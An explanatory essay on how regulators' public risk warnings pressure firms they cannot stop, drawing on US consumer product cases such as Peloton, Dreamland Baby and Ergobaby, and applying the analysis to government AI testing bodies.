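# Government public risk warnings as leverage over firms that regulators cannot stop

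## What a public warning is and how it can move a firm

A public risk warning is an official statement telling the public that an identified product or firm may cause harm. Food and drug agencies, consumer product regulators and financial supervisors issue these warnings, usually because people need to know something quickly. The firm may lose customers, investors or contracts as a result, and a firm that sees such a loss coming has a reason to fix the problem first. Leverage is the change in a firm's conduct that a warning, or the prospect of one, produces. It matters most to a public body that can examine a product but has no power to keep it off the market.

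### What a warning is not

A public warning binds nobody, whereas a ban or a recall order binds the firm whether or not anyone believes the regulator. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees household goods, uses both kinds of measure. Its notices remind readers that federal law prohibits anyone from selling a recalled product, whether the Commission ordered the recall or the firm agreed to it. Buyers are also usually offered a remedy in a recall, such as a refund, repair or replacement. Most of these recalls are voluntary, according to Consumer Federation of America's *The Growing Challenge of E-Commerce and Product Safety*, so the agency has to negotiate. When a firm will not agree, CPSC can issue a unilateral warning, which does not need the firm's consent. *CPSC Issues Weekly Record Level of Product Safety Notices*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes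 a batch of these warnings, in which CPSC urged consumers to stop using the products immediately and noted that the manufacturer, distributor or retailer had not agreed to a recall. Such a warning does not itself take the product off sale or get anyone a refund.

To fine a firm, the state must first establish a breach, and the law limits the amount. The loss from a warning depends instead on how customers and investors react, and may range from nothing to the whole business.

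Rating schemes grade every member of a group on one scale, including those with nothing wrong. After devolution in 1999, England published performance ratings for its schools and hospitals, while Wales relied on what *Does 'naming and shaming' work for schools and hospitals?* calls "trust and altruism". Reported performance on each government's main objectives was worse in Wales. This is decent evidence that publicity can change conduct, but the schools and hospitals answered to the governments that graded them, unlike a private firm facing a body with no power over it.

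General advice names a hazard but not the firms behind it. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking hurt cigarette sales, but it put no single company at a disadvantage against its rivals, and the industry could fight back together. A firm singled out by a warning has no such allies. Merely releasing records is also different from issuing a warning. *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, covers statements that invite public attention and may harm the persons they identify, but not decisions to make records available.

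### Informing, punishing and threatening

Warnings are a form of adverse publicity, which includes any agency statement that draws attention to the agency's action or view and may harm whoever it identifies. For the same 1973 project, the law professor Ernest Gellhorn drew the main distinction, between publicity meant to inform and publicity used as a sanction. Publicity meant to inform can harm a firm as a side effect, because an agency cannot precisely control what an announcement does. Gellhorn explains in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* that an agency may use publicity as a sanction to punish, to deter, or to push a firm into settling.

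In *Regulatory Shaming*, Yadin (2019) gives that name to the second kind, in which agencies publish negative information about private firms to further public-interest goals. Fisse, in *The Use of Publicity as a Criminal Sanction Against Business Corporations*, discusses the most extreme form, in which publicity is a formal penalty meant to lower a company's prestige and financial loss is secondary.

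In practice one press release often both warns the public and punishes the firm, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which the agency intended. A rough test is to ask whether the agency would still publish if the firm had already removed the danger. Publishing would then punish the firm just as much, but it would lose most of its value as a warning unless people still had the old product at home. Under the ACUS recommendation, which relies on much the same idea, an agency should, if feasible, let a firm stop a practice instead of publicising it when stopping at once would avert the harm.

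That offer introduces a third thing, the private threat. A regulator tells a firm what it has found and implies that it will tell the public unless something changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked this way for years. It could ask courts for seizures and injunctions, both slow and costly, but it could not order a firm to recall a dangerous food. So it asked for "voluntary" recalls and held its legal tools and publicity in reserve. Gellhorn judged the threat of publicity "usually the most potent persuader" of these. He reports a similar pattern at the Securities and Exchange Commission, where the fear of a public hearing was normally enough to make a company reword the document it was using to sell shares.

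In the most striking of his cases, the government had no legal power over the conduct. In 1971 President Nixon froze prices and wages but only asked companies not to raise dividends. When six firms appeared to ignore him, the Cost of Living Council, which ran the controls, sent their chief executives telegrams and read the text out at a televised news conference. Five firms backed down at a meeting days later, and the sixth soon followed. The Council also wired 1,250 of the country's largest corporations asking for their cooperation, and there were no further dividend increases during the freeze. Two of the original six firms had not declared an increase; the Council had misread their announcements.

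The six were publicized, while the prospect of publicity was enough for the 1,250. A successful threat may leave no public trace, whereas a unilateral warning often follows a failed negotiation, so counting warnings misses many of the method's successes. *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (Product Safety Letter, 2026), an opinion piece, counts 422 CPSC recalls that year and estimates that there would have been 541 if every firm named in the agency's warnings had cooperated. The difference of 119, or 22% of the larger figure, suggests that many firms can tolerate a warning. We can't tell from these figures how many of the 422 recalls happened because firms feared a warning, since some firms would have recalled their products anyway.

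### Bodies that test AI models

An AI testing body is a government unit that evaluates AI models, the trained systems behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Britain launched the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), at the end of 2023, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). AISI is a research organisation inside a government department and says it has £66 million a year. Its US counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was called CAISI until it became CAISSI in 2026. It is allocated $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A model evaluation tests what a model can do, such as how much it helps with a cyber attack, or how well its safeguards stop misuse. To run one before a product goes on sale, the body needs an access agreement, under which a developer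 lets it examine a model. The US agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, which counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026. All five of the largest US developers had joined by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Microsoft also made a similar agreement with AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI ahead of public release*. Neither body can veto a release. The trade association techUK (2024) told its members that AISI is not a regulator and does not intend its results to certify models as "safe" or "unsafe", and the developer still decides whether to release.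 The White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

A pre-release finding is a result from such a test on a model that is not yet on the market. Suppose the finding is bad and the developer does not want to act on it.

### When a firm gives way

The firm's choice comes down to three quantities. Let C be the cost of the fix, including any delay to the product. Let p be the probability, as the firm sees it, that the body publishes if the firm refuses. Let L be the loss publication would bring. A firm that cares only about money gives way when

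p × L > C, or, put the other way, when p > C / L.

Suppose a fix costs $40 million. If publication would cost the firm $200 million, the threshold is 40/200, and the firm yields once it thinks publication is more than 20% likely. If publication would cost only $50 million, the threshold rises to 80%. If publication would cost less than $40 million, the firm does better to accept the bad press, even if publication is certain.

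The threat of a warning works only to the extent that complying reduces the loss a firm expects. Suppose publication would cost the firm $200 million, and the firm puts the chance of publication at 50% if it refuses to fix the problem and 35% if it fixes it, because the body likes to publish or somebody may leak. If the loss would be the same in both cases, the 15-point reduction is worth only $30 million, less than the $40 million the firm would give up by complying, so it refuses. A body that wants leverage must therefore convince the firm that it will publish if the firm refuses, and that it will hold back, or at least report the repair, if the firm complies, though the second promise is awkward for a body whose purpose is to inform the public.

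Real firms also have other reasons to repair a product, such as avoiding lawsuits or keeping the good opinion of their staff, and these lower the net cost of the fix. The figures are guesses. Van Erp, in *Shaming and Compliance*, notes that the threat of negative publicity can in theory be stronger than a formal legal sanction, but that its effects are hard to predict and control. Event studies and sales data give some idea of past losses, but a firm acts on its own forecast.

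The body cannot set the probability p just by announcing it, because once a firm has refused, the threat has failed and the body must still have a reason to publish. It will publish only if the benefit to the public exceeds what it loses in future cooperation. If a warning would spare the public $60 million of harm but forfeit early access that the body values at $90 million, the body will stay silent. A developer that can do the same sum will put p near zero and refuse to make the fix, even if a warning would cost it $200 million. If the developer is unsure how the body values these things and puts the chance of publication at 30%, it will make the $40 million fix when the loss from a warning is $200 million and refuse when the loss is $50 million.

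A consumer regulator worries less about losing access, since it can buy a tap in a shop. An AI testing body can buy access to a released model, but usually not to an unreleased one or to one without its safeguards. AISI's director observed in March 2025 that no regulation required developers to share models before release, and said they did so because they wanted insight into dangers in their own software (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive,' UK institute*). That motive helps the testing body, because a developer that withdraws access loses free, expert testing.

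The body can also change this calculation by committing in advance to publish any finding above a stated level of severity, so that the decision isn't left to officials who would rather avoid conflict. A record of having published has a similar effect, because one warning issued today despite its drawbacks raises p in every later negotiation. But a developer that knows about the commitment or the record before signing may decide not to sign.

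### The argument in five premises

The case that warnings give a body leverage over a firm it cannot stop rests on these claims:

1. The body may lawfully publish what it has found.
2. It is right often enough, and people believe it.
3. Someone the firm depends on reacts: customers, investors, insurers, business partners or other parts of government.
4. The resulting loss exceeds the cost of complying, after allowing for the chance that the body never publishes.
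5. Publishing does not do more harm than silence, counting the access the body may lose.

Each of the five premises can fail separately, and one failure is enough. Even if each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

The first can fail because of a statute, a contract or a lack of standing. According to techUK, AISI's practice was to publish selected results and restrict material that was proprietary, sensitive or relevant to national security. A useful warning may need that restricted material. Tom's Hardware noted that the US centre still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026.

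It is harder to make a warning accurate for AI than for taps. AISI calls model evaluations "a new and rapidly evolving science", and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objects in *Safety first?*, its critique of the field, that tests of a model reveal very little about the overall safety of a product built on it. A developer can raise that objection in public on the day of the warning, and the objection will often be partly right.

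Gellhorn offers a checklist for the third and fourth premises that is still useful. The coercive effect of publicity depends on how strongly the public disapproves of the conduct, how much the firm needs a good name, how far the damage spreads beyond the offending activity, and how likely the news is to reach people. A seller that can reopen under another name has little need to protect its current one. A large AI developer with business customers plausibly depends heavily on its reputation, but a finding of dangerous capability may attract those customers, since a model that is very good at breaking into networks is probably also good at ordinary programming.

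The fifth premise can fail even when the other four hold. A warning may inform people who would misuse the model, and it may lead the developer to end the access that produced the finding. Developers have withheld access even without a warning. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* relayed Politico's reporting that in 2024 three of the four major developers had not given AISI the pre-release access they had agreed to. Participation was much wider by 2026, so the testing bodies had more access to lose.

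## Naming a manufacturer under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act

CPSC can warn the public about a dangerous product without a court's permission, but before it names the manufacturer it must follow the procedure in section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act (15 U.S.C. 2055(b)). For household goods, this procedure largely determines whether and when the agency may lawfully publish its findings.

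### Notice, objection and lawsuit

The procedure applies whenever the public could readily work out from a disclosure who made a product or whose brand it carries. Under U.S. Congress' *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), as since amended, it binds individual commissioners and staff speaking officially as well as the Commission as a body. A warning about a kettle, say, would go through these steps:

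1. At least 15 days before publication, CPSC sends the firm a summary of the information, as far as that is practicable, and gives it a reasonable opportunity to comment.
2. CPSC takes reasonable steps to assure that the information is accurate, that disclosing it is fair in the circumstances, and that disclosure is reasonably related to the purposes of the Act. If the firm asks, CPSC publishes the firm's comments, or a summary of them, with the warning.
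3. If the firm claims that a document is inaccurate and CPSC decides to publish it anyway, CPSC gives at least five days' notice of the date.
4. Before that date the firm may ask a federal district court to block publication. The court can do so if CPSC failed to take the reasonable steps.

The suit stops the warning only if a judge orders CPSC to hold it back. If CPSC asks for a fast hearing, the judge must rule within 30 days of the request. If the periods ran one after another and a judge held the warning back throughout, the delay would total 50 days. A kettle selling 1,000 units a week would reach about 7,000 more homes in that time.

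Because the court asks whether CPSC took reasonable steps, the legality of a warning may depend on how carefully CPSC prepared it rather than on whether it turns out to be true.

CPSC can shorten either waiting period by publishing a finding that public health and safety require less notice. The shortened period has no minimum length, but CPSC's duties on accuracy and fairness still apply. The whole procedure, including the firm's right to sue under it, does not apply when CPSC has reasonable cause to believe that the product violates a safety rule it enforces, when it has gone to court over an imminent hazard, or when the information concerns a rulemaking or another formal proceeding. So CPSC can almost immediately name the maker of a toy that violates the federal toy standard, but it must follow the full procedure before naming the maker of a dangerous product that violates no rule.

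A separate bar covers the reports that section 15(b) of the Act requires companies to make to CPSC about possible hazards in their products. CPSC generally may not publish these reports unless it issues a complaint seeking an order against the product, accepts a written settlement, gets the firm's consent, or publishes the health and safety finding. The bar does not apply to products that CPSC has taken to court as imminent hazards or reasonably believes violate a rule. The bar is understandable, since firms would report less if each report might become a press release. But it also gives a firm that has reported a hazard bargaining power, because the firm's consent is often the easiest way for CPSC to publish. An AI testing body that relies on developers for access to unreleased models is in much the same position as CPSC.

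If the Commission finds that it has published inaccurate or misleading information that reflects badly on a product or a firm, it must take reasonable steps to retract it in a manner equivalent to the original publication. A firm can request a retraction, but the Commission decides whether its own statement was wrong. It must also have procedures to keep its safety information accurate, even when it does not name a firm.

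### How the courts and Congress changed the procedure

CPSC cannot avoid these requirements by releasing its records to people who request them. In *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* (1980), the Supreme Court held unanimously that section 6(b) covers records released on request as well as statements the agency makes on its own initiative. CPSC had collected accident reports from television manufacturers, and consumer groups requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. CPSC was ready to release the reports, but the manufacturers sued.

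Congress loosened the procedure in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The act cut the first wait from 30 days to 15 and the second from ten to five, and it let CPSC shorten them further without first publishing a finding in the Federal Register. A firm could no longer count on a month's delay, and CPSC could publish within days if it was in a hurry. The act also widened the exception for suspected rule violations, created the 30-day limit for judges, and set up a public database of complaints, which has its own rules.

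### Peloton

The best-known use of that speed involved the Tread+, a $4,295 Peloton treadmill that could pull children and pets under its rear. No mandatory federal standard covered treadmills, so CPSC could not simply cite a rule that Peloton had broken.

- **18 March 2021:** Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, told owners that a child had died in an accident involving a Tread+. The company and CPSC were then in talks. Peloton later said that it had offered a joint announcement about the danger of ignoring the safety instructions.
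- **17 April 2021:** CPSC issued a unilateral warning, telling households with small children or pets to stop using the machine. It knew of 39 incidents, including the death, and it invoked the finding that public health and safety required quick notice.
- **The same day:** Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and told customers that they could keep using the treadmill if they followed the instructions.
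- **19 April 2021:** On the first trading day after the warning, Peloton's shares fell by about 7%.
- **5 May 2021:** Peloton and CPSC announced a recall of about 125,000 machines, with refunds. Foley admitted that the company had made a mistake in its first response. The shares fell by almost 15% that day, a loss of roughly $4 billion in market value.
- **6 May 2021:** Peloton estimated that the recall would reduce its revenue for the quarter by $165 million.
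- **January 2023:** Peloton agreed to a civil penalty of about $19 million for reporting the hazard late and for distributing recalled treadmills.

Peloton gave in 18 days after the warning, having refused before it. The prospect of a warning had therefore not persuaded the company, even though it was in direct talks with CPSC and must have known that a warning was possible. It may have thought that CPSC would not publish, or that customers would believe Peloton if it did. Once CPSC had published, Peloton could no longer hope that the agency would stay silent, and each day of denial brought more bad press and the risk of another injured child.

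Bad publicity does not account for all of the $4 billion fall in Peloton's market value. The larger drop came with the recall, when investors learned that Peloton would pay refunds and stop selling the machine, and technology and "stay-at-home" shares were also weak that spring. If anything, the two drops suggest that after the warning, investors still expected Peloton to avoid a full recall.

Peloton also faced pressures other than publicity. CPSC could have started a case to compel a recall, and it could seek a penalty for late reporting, as it eventually did. Injured families could sue. Peloton also sold an expensive product under its own name to people who would use it for years, often with a monthly subscription. A body should not expect the same result if it has no legal power to back its warning and the firm has less to lose.

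### More warnings, about firms that are harder to reach

Since then CPSC has made unilateral warnings a routine tool. In January 2026 CPSC (2026) reported 542 recalls and warnings together over the previous year, 32% more than the year before, but did not count the warnings separately. The 422 recalls counted in Product Safety Letter were up 28%. Working backwards from those figures gives a rough count of warnings for two years:

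| Year | Recalls and warnings | Recalls | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 411 | about 330 | about 81 |
| 2025 | 541 or 542 | 422 | about 120 |

Warnings rose by nearly half on this estimate, faster than recalls. The increase is approximate because rounding could move the 2024 figure by a few either way, and the two tallies may not cover exactly the same period.

The firms named are mostly foreign companies selling through online marketplaces. One warning concerned an electric heater that people put in a bath or bucket to warm the water. According to CPSC, there were 29 reports of heaters igniting, melting, smoking or overheating, and the Chinese manufacturer, Ningbo Ocean International Trading, had not responded to requests for information or a recall. CPSC's *Electric Immersion Water Heaters*, a notice about similar heaters that sold for about $35 on Amazon, offered buyers no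 remedy because the manufacturer was refusing to cooperate.

A company like this has little reputation to protect and may have no US office. A warning is still worth issuing so that buyers throw the heater away, but it gives CPSC little leverage over the manufacturer.

Marketplaces are easier to influence. CPSC reported more than 88,250 notices in 2025 asking online platforms to take down listings for recalled or illegal products, about 50% more than in 2024. It also reported that Chinese goods made up about a third of the consumer imports it oversees and more than three-quarters of the violations it had identified since 2017. The share of violations partly reflects where its inspectors chose to look.

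### Is section 6(b) a gag rule?

Critics of section 6(b) have long called it a gag rule. Shortly after the Peloton warning, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Jan Schakowsky introduced a bill to repeal the section. They argue that a manufacturer can use the notice period and the threat of a lawsuit to delay or weaken a warning while people keep using the product.

CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, disagrees. His agency's January 2026 review cited the record number of unilateral warnings as proof that they are "entirely possible without new regulations or statutory amendment". He had argued similarly as an ordinary commissioner in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak on the Retraction* (2024), which described section 6(b) as due process for the timely release of accurate safety information, and "not a gag order".

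CPSC issues some 120 warnings in a year, which refutes the strongest version of the complaint, that section 6(b) keeps the agency from warning the public. But the total is weak evidence about the cases that worry the critics, in which a large company with good lawyers contests every sentence. A seller in China that never responds to the agency will not comment on a draft warning or go to a district court. Many dangerous products also violate a mandatory rule, which exempts them from the notice procedure. Of the 422 recalls in 2025, 208 involved such violations, and if the share among warnings was similar, the procedure did not apply to about half of them. A better test would be how often CPSC dropped, delayed or softened a warning after a firm objected, which cannot be determined from a count of published warnings.

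Manufacturers raised a different complaint in 2026 and asked for a formal procedure for determining whether a product is hazardous. The dispute over weighted sleepwear for babies helps explain why a firm might want one.

### A commissioner's campaign against weighted sleep sacks

Dreamland Baby sells sleep sacks and swaddles with weight sewn into the fabric, and says it sold more than a million of them in six years. In June 2022 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised against weighted sleep products for infants because no study had documented their safety in an ordinary, unobserved setting. Federal health agencies adopted the advice.

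In November 2023 CPSC commissioner Richard Trumka Jr. proposed that staff start work on a mandatory standard. The commission voted the idea down 3–1, and the chairman explained that the agency had not yet done the research a proposed rule would need. Trumka then called weighted infant sleepwear hazardous in statements and social media posts, linked to a newspaper article that named Dreamland, and wrote to retailers urging them to stop selling the products. The letters linked to a product search that turned up Dreamland's goods. The company alleges that it got no advance notice and that Trumka's actions led retailers to drop its products. According to Reason's *Defaming Businesses Doesn't Protect Consumers*, an opinion piece hostile to Trumka, he announced in April 2024 that Target, Walmart and other large retailers would stop selling weighted swaddles.

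Trumka had just lost the vote on a rule and could not order anyone to act, but retailers still responded to his warning. A shop that drops one type of sleep sack loses few sales, whereas a shop that keeps selling it after a federal official has warned of infant deaths takes on a legal and reputational risk. A manufacturer can therefore lose most of its market through pressure on retailers, even if it never gives in.

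There was little evidence that weighted products were either dangerous or safe. CPSC data from January 2011 to April 2024 contained 13 incidents with these products, including five deaths. Reviewers for a voluntary standards group found no pattern among the incidents, but that does not show that the products are safe. The five deaths alone also cannot show that the weight was to blame, because some infants die in their sleep whatever they wear.

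In July 2024, Dreamland asked CPSC to retract Trumka's statements and a line on the agency's website that told parents not to use weighted blankets or swaddles. The Commission voted 3–0, with two abstentions, to keep the website advice. Trumka did not take part in the decision on his own statements. Two commissioners opposed retracting them and two abstained, so the statements were not retracted. Feldman and Dziak, the two who abstained, objected that the process had consisted of one letter from the company and a draft reply from staff, with no opportunity for rebuttal or for commissioners to weigh evidence. They also worried about setting a precedent that would let a majority force a dissenting commissioner to publish retractions on his own letterhead and social media accounts.

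Dreamland Baby sued in November 2024. In *Dreamland Baby Co. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed six of the company's seven claims. The claim against Trumka depended on whether linking to an article or a product search identifies a manufacturer under section 6(b). The judge doubted the government's position that a link could never do so, but dismissed the claim because Dreamland had to show a clear violation of the statute and this one was questionable at best. The surviving claim was that CPSC had acted arbitrarily in publishing its advice and refusing to retract it. It was unclear from the agency's letter whether officials had relied on their own incident data or had merely repeated the health agencies' advice.

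A year later, on 25 September 2026, the judge returned the matter to CPSC because the agency had not adequately explained its stance or its refusal to retract (Berg, 2026, *CPSC Told To Explain Warning Against Weighted Baby Blankets*). After 26 months, Dreamland had obtained only an order for CPSC to explain itself better. In a separate California case, Dreamland is seeking $90 million over Trumka's comments. The government asked that court in October to dismiss the claim, arguing that the statements were true and made without malice (Field, 2026, *CPSC Seeks Toss Of Baby Sleep Sack Maker's $90M Suit*). A second company, Nested Bean, has also sued CPSC and the health agencies, and Pacific Legal Foundation's *Plaintiff's Memorandum in Support of Response in Opposition* (2026) opposes the government's motion to dismiss that suit.

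The weakness of section 6(b) for a manufacturer is that most of its protection comes before publication, when the firm can comment or go to court. If an official publishes without notice, the firm loses that chance, and the Commission has to retract only if it finds that the information it published was inaccurate or misleading.

President Trump removed Trumka and two other commissioners in May 2025. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026) reported that an appeals court upheld the removals in September 2026 and a judge formally closed the case that November. Dziak resigned in August 2025, after he and Feldman had voted to delegate nearly all of the Commission's authority to the chairman. As of April 2026, no court had ruled on whether that delegation was legal, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls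 and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2026). Section 6(b) requires "the Commission" to publish the finding that shortens the wait, so a firm that received less than 15 days' notice while Feldman served alone could argue that he had no power to make the finding. The Senate had approved two more commissioners by August 2026, according to MSLaw's *Recapping a Busy Few Weeks at the Consumer Product Safety Commission*. That should weaken the argument against new warnings, but firms could still raise it against earlier ones.

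### Going to court over an imminent hazard

CPSC can go to court as well as publish warnings. Section 12 of the Act lets the government sue over a product that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. On 22 July 2026 the government sued under this section for the first time since 1987, against the Chinese manufacturer and seller of another immersion heater, sold under the name Lakkzoom.

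The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Declaratory and Ancillary Relief* (2026) contains much firmer evidence than anything in the sleep sack dispute. CPSC had identified at least 235 fire-related incidents since December 2022, among more than 98,000 heaters sold. It hung three heaters above layers of cheesecloth and plugged them in without water. Flames escaped from each within about 70 seconds, and the cloth caught fire within about two and a half minutes. Half-submerged heaters burned through the side of a plastic bucket. Similarly priced competing models with an automatic cut-off did not ignite when CPSC ran them dry. These remain allegations until the government proves them, but another laboratory could repeat the tests.

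On the day of the suit, CPSC (2026) also warned the public to stop using the heaters and dispose of them. Filing a section 12 case removes the notice and comment requirements for that product, so CPSC can name the firm at once while the court considers measures that a warning cannot impose. The government asked the court for an end to sales and imports, direct notice to known buyers, and a mandatory recall with full refunds.

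The sellers might ignore a warning alone for financial reasons. At $20 to $40 each, 98,000 heaters brought in between $2 million and $4 million. Refunding every buyer would cost all of that, while ignoring the warning would cost only future sales under one brand. A court order changes the calculation if somebody can enforce it. In *A New Era in CPSC Enforcement* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter doubts the practical effect of an order because it is unclear whether the defendants have any presence in the United States. The firm also notes that neither the complaint nor the warning indicates whether CPSC had first asked the defendants for a voluntary recall.

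The process is also slow. The government sued more than three and a half years after customers first reported fires in late 2022. The next case may move faster, since Feldman described section 12 as a way to get "swift judicial relief" and CPSC (2026) has set up a task force to find more cases.

Amazon, by contrast, is subject to US courts. CPSC announced that in November 2026 a federal court in Maryland dismissed the company's challenge to CPSC orders covering more than 400,000 hazardous products. The case depended on whether the Act applies to Amazon when it stores and ships goods for other sellers. If the ruling stands, CPSC will often be able to hold a large American company responsible when the manufacturer does not respond.

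## Publishing complaints the agency has not verified

In March 2011 CPSC opened SaferProducts.gov, the complaints database that Congress had ordered in 2008. A complaint there can name a manufacturer even though nobody at CPSC has checked whether it is true.

### How a complaint reaches the public

The U.S. Congress set the rules in section 6A of the Consumer Product Safety Act. Consumers, government agencies, health professionals, child service providers and public safety bodies may submit reports. A report must describe the product, name its manufacturer or brand owner, and describe a harm "relating to" the product's use. A risk of injury counts as harm, even if nobody was hurt. Submitters must also give their contact details, confirm that the information is true to the best of their knowledge, and agree to the report's publication. CPSC does not reveal their identity to the public and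 gives it to the manufacturer only with their written consent.

CPSC must send the report to the manufacturer within five business days, where practicable, and post it by the tenth business day after that, so a complaint normally appears within three weeks. In August 2011 Congress added two possible delays. If a report lacks a model or serial number, CPSC must ask the reporter for one, or for a photograph, and gets five more business days to post the report. If the firm claims that the report is materially inaccurate before it is posted, CPSC must hold it for up to five more days. Under the original law, considering such a claim did not extend the deadline.

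Under CPSC's regulations, information is materially inaccurate if it is false or misleading and important enough to affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the product. The firm has to prove the inaccuracy. If it does, CPSC can reject the information, correct it, or add information to fix the inaccuracy. The firm can also have its own comments posted with the report. CPSC must display a clear notice that it does not guarantee the accuracy, completeness or adequacy of the database.

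Congress exempted these reports from section 6(b), which would have required CPSC to take reasonable steps to assure the accuracy of each one. The exemption does not cover the hazard reports companies file about their own products, or other information CPSC chooses to add.

The exemption saves the time that CPSC would otherwise spend investigating, and the deadline prevents officials from delaying publication indefinitely. The exemption doesn't save time on notice, because the two ordinary waiting periods under section 6(b) total 20 days, while a disputed complaint can take about four weeks to appear.

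### A death in a baby carrier

The first lawsuit over the database concerned a baby who died in Maryland in 2011. His mother was picking strawberries with him in a soft Ergobaby carrier when she noticed that he was not breathing. A local government agency reported the death to CPSC that September, writing that the medical examiner was calling the case "sudden infant death from the infant carrier".

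The examiner had not blamed the carrier. The autopsy gave the diagnosis as sudden unexplained death in infancy and the manner of death as undetermined. It added that breathing exhaled air in the heat could have contributed, and that some form of asphyxia could not be ruled out. Ergobaby objected to the report, and kept objecting as CPSC revised it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Company Doe v. Tenenbaum* (2012) sets out the successive versions:

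| Version | Account of the death | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | "Sudden infant death from the infant carrier" | CPSC accepted that this was materially inaccurate |
| 12 October 2011 | No sign of asphyxia from the baby's position, but rebreathing in the heat could have contributed | CPSC accepted that this was materially inaccurate |
| About 17 October 2011 | No physical or medical cause, case undetermined | Ergobaby sued to stop publication |
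| January 2012 | The same, with the word "Performance" removed from the product's name | CPSC rejected a further objection and planned to publish |

By January CPSC had also opened its own investigation and obtained better evidence. Fire department records showed that the crew had seen an object in the baby's airway and tried to remove it. A pathologist working for Ergobaby concluded that the baby had choked. CPSC's reviewer, an engineering psychologist, agreed but suggested that the carrier might have hidden signs of the baby's distress from people nearby. A more senior CPSC official disputed that the baby had choked, without explaining why. CPSC left all of this out of the version it planned to publish.

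### The ruling on the report

In July 2012 Judge Alexander Williams permanently barred CPSC from publishing the report. He held that the decision to publish was a final agency action, so he could review it under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenges to federal agencies. The act lets a judge set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", such as one that the agency did not rationally connect to the facts.

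Judge Williams found no such connection. The report had to describe a harm relating to use of the carrier, but it showed only that the baby was in the carrier when he died. CPSC's reviewer had speculated about heat, bending and masked distress, and had conceded that the carrier might not have been the cause. CPSC asked Williams to defer to its broad reading of "relating to", but he found it unreasonable. The agency's argument would be weaker today because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024.

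CPSC had also departed from its own practice without explanation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had found that CPSC accepted five claims of inaccuracy because the evidence did not show that the product was the source of the problem. In one, a customer blamed a stove for a gas leak that a technician later traced to a loose pipe.

Finally, Williams held that the report was materially inaccurate. CPSC stressed that every statement in it was true. He answered that true statements can still mislead, and that parents who read that a baby had been placed in a carrier and then died would be put off buying one.

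CPSC withdrew its appeal in December 2012, so no higher court reviewed these conclusions. They are one district judge's view, and other courts need not follow them.

### The ruling on secrecy

Ergobaby had sued as "Company Doe" and asked the court to seal the file. Williams took nine months to decide that request, while the case went ahead in secret. When he ruled for the company, he let it keep the pseudonym, and he later adopted its proposed redactions to his 73-page opinion. The redacted version came out in October 2012, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Holds That CPSC's Decision to Publish Report of Harm* (2012). In some passages, readers could not tell what had happened or which product was involved.

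Three consumer groups appealed against the secrecy and continued after CPSC dropped out. In April 2014 they won in the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland. In *Company Doe v. Public Citizen*, Judges Floyd and Hamilton (2014) both supported unsealing the case, though Hamilton wrote separately. Floyd's opinion for the court held that the sealing violated the public's First Amendment right of access to court records, and that possible damage to a company's reputation did not justify overriding it. Ergobaby had won the right to keep a report off a database, but not the right to litigate in secret. The court also found no credible evidence that disclosure would hurt the company, especially after a judgment in its favour.

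Ergobaby then identified itself as Company Doe, according to Mondaq's *Looking to Litigate in Secret Fourth Circuit Creates Hurdles for Product Manufacturers*. The ban on posting the report on SaferProducts.gov remained in force, as a lawyer for the manufacturers' association pointed out in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Silverman Comments on Ruling Unsealing Records in Challenge to Public Listing* (2014). But anyone can read every version of the report in the unredacted opinion, along with the judge's reasons for rejecting it.

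A manufacturer that sues over a complaint will probably bring it to the attention of far more people than would have found it in the database. For most manufacturers, posting a comment is presumably cheaper and safer.

### Endorsing a complaint or passing it on

CPSC endorses a report when it puts its own judgment behind the contents, and relays one when it passes the contents on without vouching for them. An agency statement that a baby carrier is dangerous is a claim about the carrier, whereas a statement that someone told the agency a baby died in it is a claim about what the agency received, and can be true even if the complaint is wrong.

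Williams doubted that consumers would distinguish between the two. In his view, publication on an official website about unsafe products gave the report the government's "stamp of approval". He dismissed the disclaimer as boilerplate and noted that on some screens people had to scroll down to find it. He may well be right, but he relied on common sense and cited no study of how people read the site. Researchers could test his claim by showing parents the same complaint with and without a prominent disclaimer and asking whether they would still buy the carrier.

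CPSC also made the Ergobaby report look endorsed by rewriting its text three times and then formally rejecting an objection to it. The more an agency checks complaints, the more reasonable it is for readers to assume that it believes the ones it posts.

Omitting the fire department records was a more serious problem than the website's appearance, because CPSC had evidence of choking that readers of the report would not have seen. Once an agency has strong evidence that a complaint is true or false, it can no longer fairly say that it doesn't know, and it should publish that evidence with the complaint or take the complaint down.

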